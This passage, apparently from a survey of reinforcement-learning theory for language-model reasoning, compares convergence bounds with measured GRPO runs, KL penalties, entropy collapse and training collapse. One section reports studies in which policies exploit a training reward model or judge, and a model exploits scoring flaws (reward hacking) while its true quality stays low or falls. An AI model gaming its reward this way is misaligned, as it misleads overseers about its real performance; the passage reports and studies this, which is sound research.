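Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a model in which training shifts probability between reasoning strategies. The derivation assumes a single training prompt, answer accuracy that has stopped changing, and equal probabilities among the valid strategies. If training raises the probability of choosing a valid strategy from a to b, both formulas have an error of order (b − a)². By Taylor expansion, a straight line can approximate almost any smooth curve with an error of this order, so a good linear fit over a short range is weak evidence for this particular mechanism.

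### Why a reward curve does not test the gradient bound

For exact gradient ascent with small steps, the learning curve determines the size of the gradient. Each update raises J by about α‖∇J‖², so the average squared norm over T updates is about the total rise divided by αT. Since the total rise cannot exceed Δ, the average is at most about Δ/(αT). This bound holds whether the curve is S-shaped, straight, or flat for a long time and then steep, so the curve's shape cannot confirm the theorem.

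Refuting the bound would require an average squared gradient norm above it, and checking for one requires L and σ. In real runs, the pass-rate curve is also not directly tied to the gradient in the bound, because Adam rescales the updates, the pass rate leaves out any KL penalty, and the test problems differ from the training problems. Batch-size experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues showed that the gradient norm in a training log is mostly sampling noise, so it can't be used in place of the true gradient norm.

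The fitted curves don't contradict the known lower bounds on the value gap either. With B = 1.7, the distance to the fitted ceiling, A = 0.645, eventually shrinks as C^(−1.7), which is faster than the 1/t limit that Mei and colleagues prove for policy gradient without a penalty. But their limit applies to plain gradient ascent on a softmax table, and it concerns the distance to the maximum reward, not to a fitted ceiling.

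Normalisation alone can change the exponent. In the two-response example without a penalty, the probability of the bad response falls as 1/t under exact gradient ascent. Dividing every update by the exact standard deviation of the reward makes it fall as 1/t². Both curves fit the S-shaped formula at late times, with B = 1 and B = 2 respectively.

### Curvature, gradient overlap and normalisation

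Ge and colleagues tested the assumptions behind their GRPO theorem. To check the link between low reward variance and low curvature, they estimated curvature with the diagonal Fisher information, computed from squared gradients of the log-probability of sampled responses. Across prompts, this estimate had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same checkpoint and almost none with the variance at other checkpoints. The link is moderate, and it is indirect because the Fisher information does not involve the reward.

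The theorem also assumes that gradients for different prompts are orthogonal. Ge and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between gradients for 4,950 pairs of prompts on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The cosines were close to zero at the start of training and later spread out to a standard deviation of about 0.13.

Even near-zero cosines between the gradients of different prompts can matter when there are many prompts. The easier GSM8K training set has 4,695 prompts. If their gradients had equal length and an average cosine of 0.001, then in one pass over the data, the updates on the other prompts would together change a given prompt's success rate 4.7 times as much as the update on that prompt itself.

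In the main comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 500 iterations with three ways of scaling the advantages. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Scaling | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by each prompt's standard deviation, as in GRPO | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
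| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The results of all three methods overlapped for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO led the version without division by about 7 percentage points on the harder problems, and the lead then narrowed to 3.

The theorem predicts an advantage for GRPO when C, which is 2.5 times the average standard deviation, is below 1. The measured value of C ended at 0.28 on the easier problems and 0.45 on the harder ones. This condition is easy to meet because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is at most 0.5, so C is at most 1.25. The condition also held during the first 100 iterations, when the methods performed alike, so Ge and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a visible gap.

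The advantage disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training set. Final accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% with GRPO, 85.4% with batch-wide scaling and 86.1% without division, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. IS-GRPO, which mostly skips prompts that the model always solves or always fails, reached 87.1%. On a harder training set, GRPO finished about 6 points above the version without division on AMC competition problems, but each was run only once.

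Ge and colleagues give two reasons why the theoretical gain is so much larger than the measured one. First, with eight responses per prompt, a group that gives any signal has between one and seven correct responses, so GRPO can weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. The exact-gradient theory has no such limit. Second, Adam cancels most of any scaling that all prompts share. Ge and colleagues do not expect the constants in their theorems to transfer to real training.

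### Falling entropy and fewer strategies

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different outputs. It fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, but it predicted performance poorly. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at every step, yet the larger batch did much better on separate benchmarks.

Without a penalty, every distribution over correct responses has the same expected reward, so convergence theorems for expected reward do not predict this fall. The path of gradient ascent explains it better, because the likelier of two correct responses gets the larger update and its lead grows. Cheng and colleagues note that without a KL penalty their model policy ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. With a penalty, however small, it keeps the base model's relative preferences among the strategies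 that survive training. That result describes the end of training, not how long it takes to get there.

They looked for the same effect in real responses by comparing the 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on 240 questions, with 16 responses each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to that question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

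Narrower sampling can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts (pass@k). *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) cites evidence that entropy collapse can substantially lower pass@k. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, training often raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

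### Plateaus and sudden collapse

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming tasks on which the starting model never produces a fully correct program in the sampled attempts, so a reward given only for fully correct programs provides no gradient. Training first on the share of tests passed raised the success rate above zero, but this reward alone stopped helping after about 100 steps. For about 450 steps after the stricter reward was restored, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose quickly.

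During such a plateau, the sampled gradient is often exactly zero. If a correct response has probability 0.001, a group of 16 responses includes a correct one only 1.6% of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of training problems with at least one correct response. Its method gives more weight to hard problems and kept more of them contributing to the gradient than GRPO did.

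Some runs improve for a long time and then suddenly collapse. Under the assumptions of the O(1/√T) theorem, one update can lower J by at most Lα²σ²/2 on average, so a sharp fall suggests that one of the assumptions has failed. The learning rate may be too large for the local curvature, the noise may have grown, or the gradient may be biased.

Khatri and colleagues linked many failures to truncation, which happens when a response reaches the length limit before it ends. In runs with 768 responses per update, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of responses were truncated, and performance did not recover without intervention. Several of their runs with GSPO, a method that uses one probability ratio for the whole response, diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout.

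*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and met a related problem with long responses. The first stage of training gave longer correct responses a larger total gradient, and the responses kept growing. Small differences between the sampling and training programs built up over training until optimisation collapsed. To fix this, the team fine-tuned the original base model on the trained model's shortest correct answers, with redundant passages removed, and then resumed reinforcement learning. As a precaution, *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores low-reward responses whose probability has changed too much since sampling.

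### When the measured reward rises and quality falls

A convergence theorem applies to the reward the optimiser receives. If that reward is only a stand-in for quality, better optimisation can make the model worse. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 by training policies against one reward model and scoring them with a larger one that served as the gold standard. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the training reward model kept rising, while its gold-standard score rose and then fell.

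*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the problem in newer models and tests whether a KL penalty prevents it. The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge (a language model that grades answers) built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and used a separate 120-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Every policy exploited the training judge in a similar way, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty under their gold standard.

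Checking only part of a response causes a similar problem. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) normally rewards both the reasoning and the final answer on knowledge questions. When a 3-billion-parameter model received only the reasoning reward, it earned a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking), but its score for correct answers stayed low.

### Who still uses the KL penalty

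Many training recipes that use automatically checked answers have dropped the KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues leave it out and cite other large training reports that do the same. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives as the reason that the penalty can hurt when the reward is exact. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which follows the public DAPO recipe, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, also set the penalty coefficient β to zero. In verl, a widely used training framework, the default β is 0.001.

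The change occurred within the OLMo family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 for its final model, while the successor, Olmo 3, was trained without a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* reports that in a 7-billion-parameter run, the divergence from the reference grew gradually as the reward rose.

Other papers keep the KL penalty. *GRADUS* (2026) and *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which train agents that act in software environments, both use β = 0.01. *Features as Rewards* uses 0.02 and replaces the reference model every 192 updates, a kind of reset that ProRL popularised. Tang and colleagues apply a penalty in their first stage and remove it in the second, arguing that it would restrict exploration.

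The experiments in favour of the penalty mostly involve rewards that miss something important:

- *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to score the relevance of search results. Without the penalty, the model lost much of its general language ability and factual knowledge.
- *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rewards based on how likely the model makes a reference answer. On tasks with no automatic check, the written reasoning tended to shrink to almost nothing, and a larger β helped to preserve it.
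- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) uses signals such as the model's own certainty as the reward. A penalty with β = 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse in response length.

By contrast, Ge and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which removing the KL penalty sped up convergence and improved results, consistent with what *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports for mathematics.

At these weights, the penalty hardly changes the optimal success rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, 5 × 10²¹ at 0.02 and 10⁴³ at 0.01. If the reference model is right one time in a million, the optimal policy is right about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at 0.02. The benefits in these experiments must therefore come mostly from the path training takes or from behaviour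 the reward does not measure. The convergence theorems do not bound either effect.

### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation for why training works in so few updates is that the constants in the theorems are loose. The two-response example supports this, since at β = 0.1 the theorem for softmax tables overstates the time needed near the optimum by a factor of about 10,000, even without a pretrained model. The constants have to cover every policy that training could reach, including many that real runs never approach.

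The other explanation is that pretrained models have useful structure that the assumptions leave out. Most earlier guarantees take little account of how good the base model is, as Huang and colleagues point out, but measurements show that it has a large effect. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with lower pretraining loss consistently did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on the same mathematics problems, and the two families' performance on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

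In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about how learning efficiency depends on the ratio of a response's token limit to the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. As this ratio approaches zero, successes become so rare that the number of samples required grows without limit. Learning is most efficient around 1, and at high ratios each round of training adds less. In their experiments the best ratio was between 1.5 and 2, which means a limit of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens for a problem that takes 4,000 on average.

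The analysis covers only problems that the base model can solve in a finite average time, and its sample bound applies to a different learning procedure from the gradient methods used in these runs. The analysis supports the idea that the base model determines how hard training is, but it doesn't explain why a few hundred Adam updates are enough.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and adding structure alone does not make the constants realistic. The guarantee for PPO-NoClip already accounts for the base model's coverage, yet at a coverage of 1,000 it required about 4 × 10²⁰ gradient steps, compared with 7,400 updates in Khatri and colleagues' longest run.
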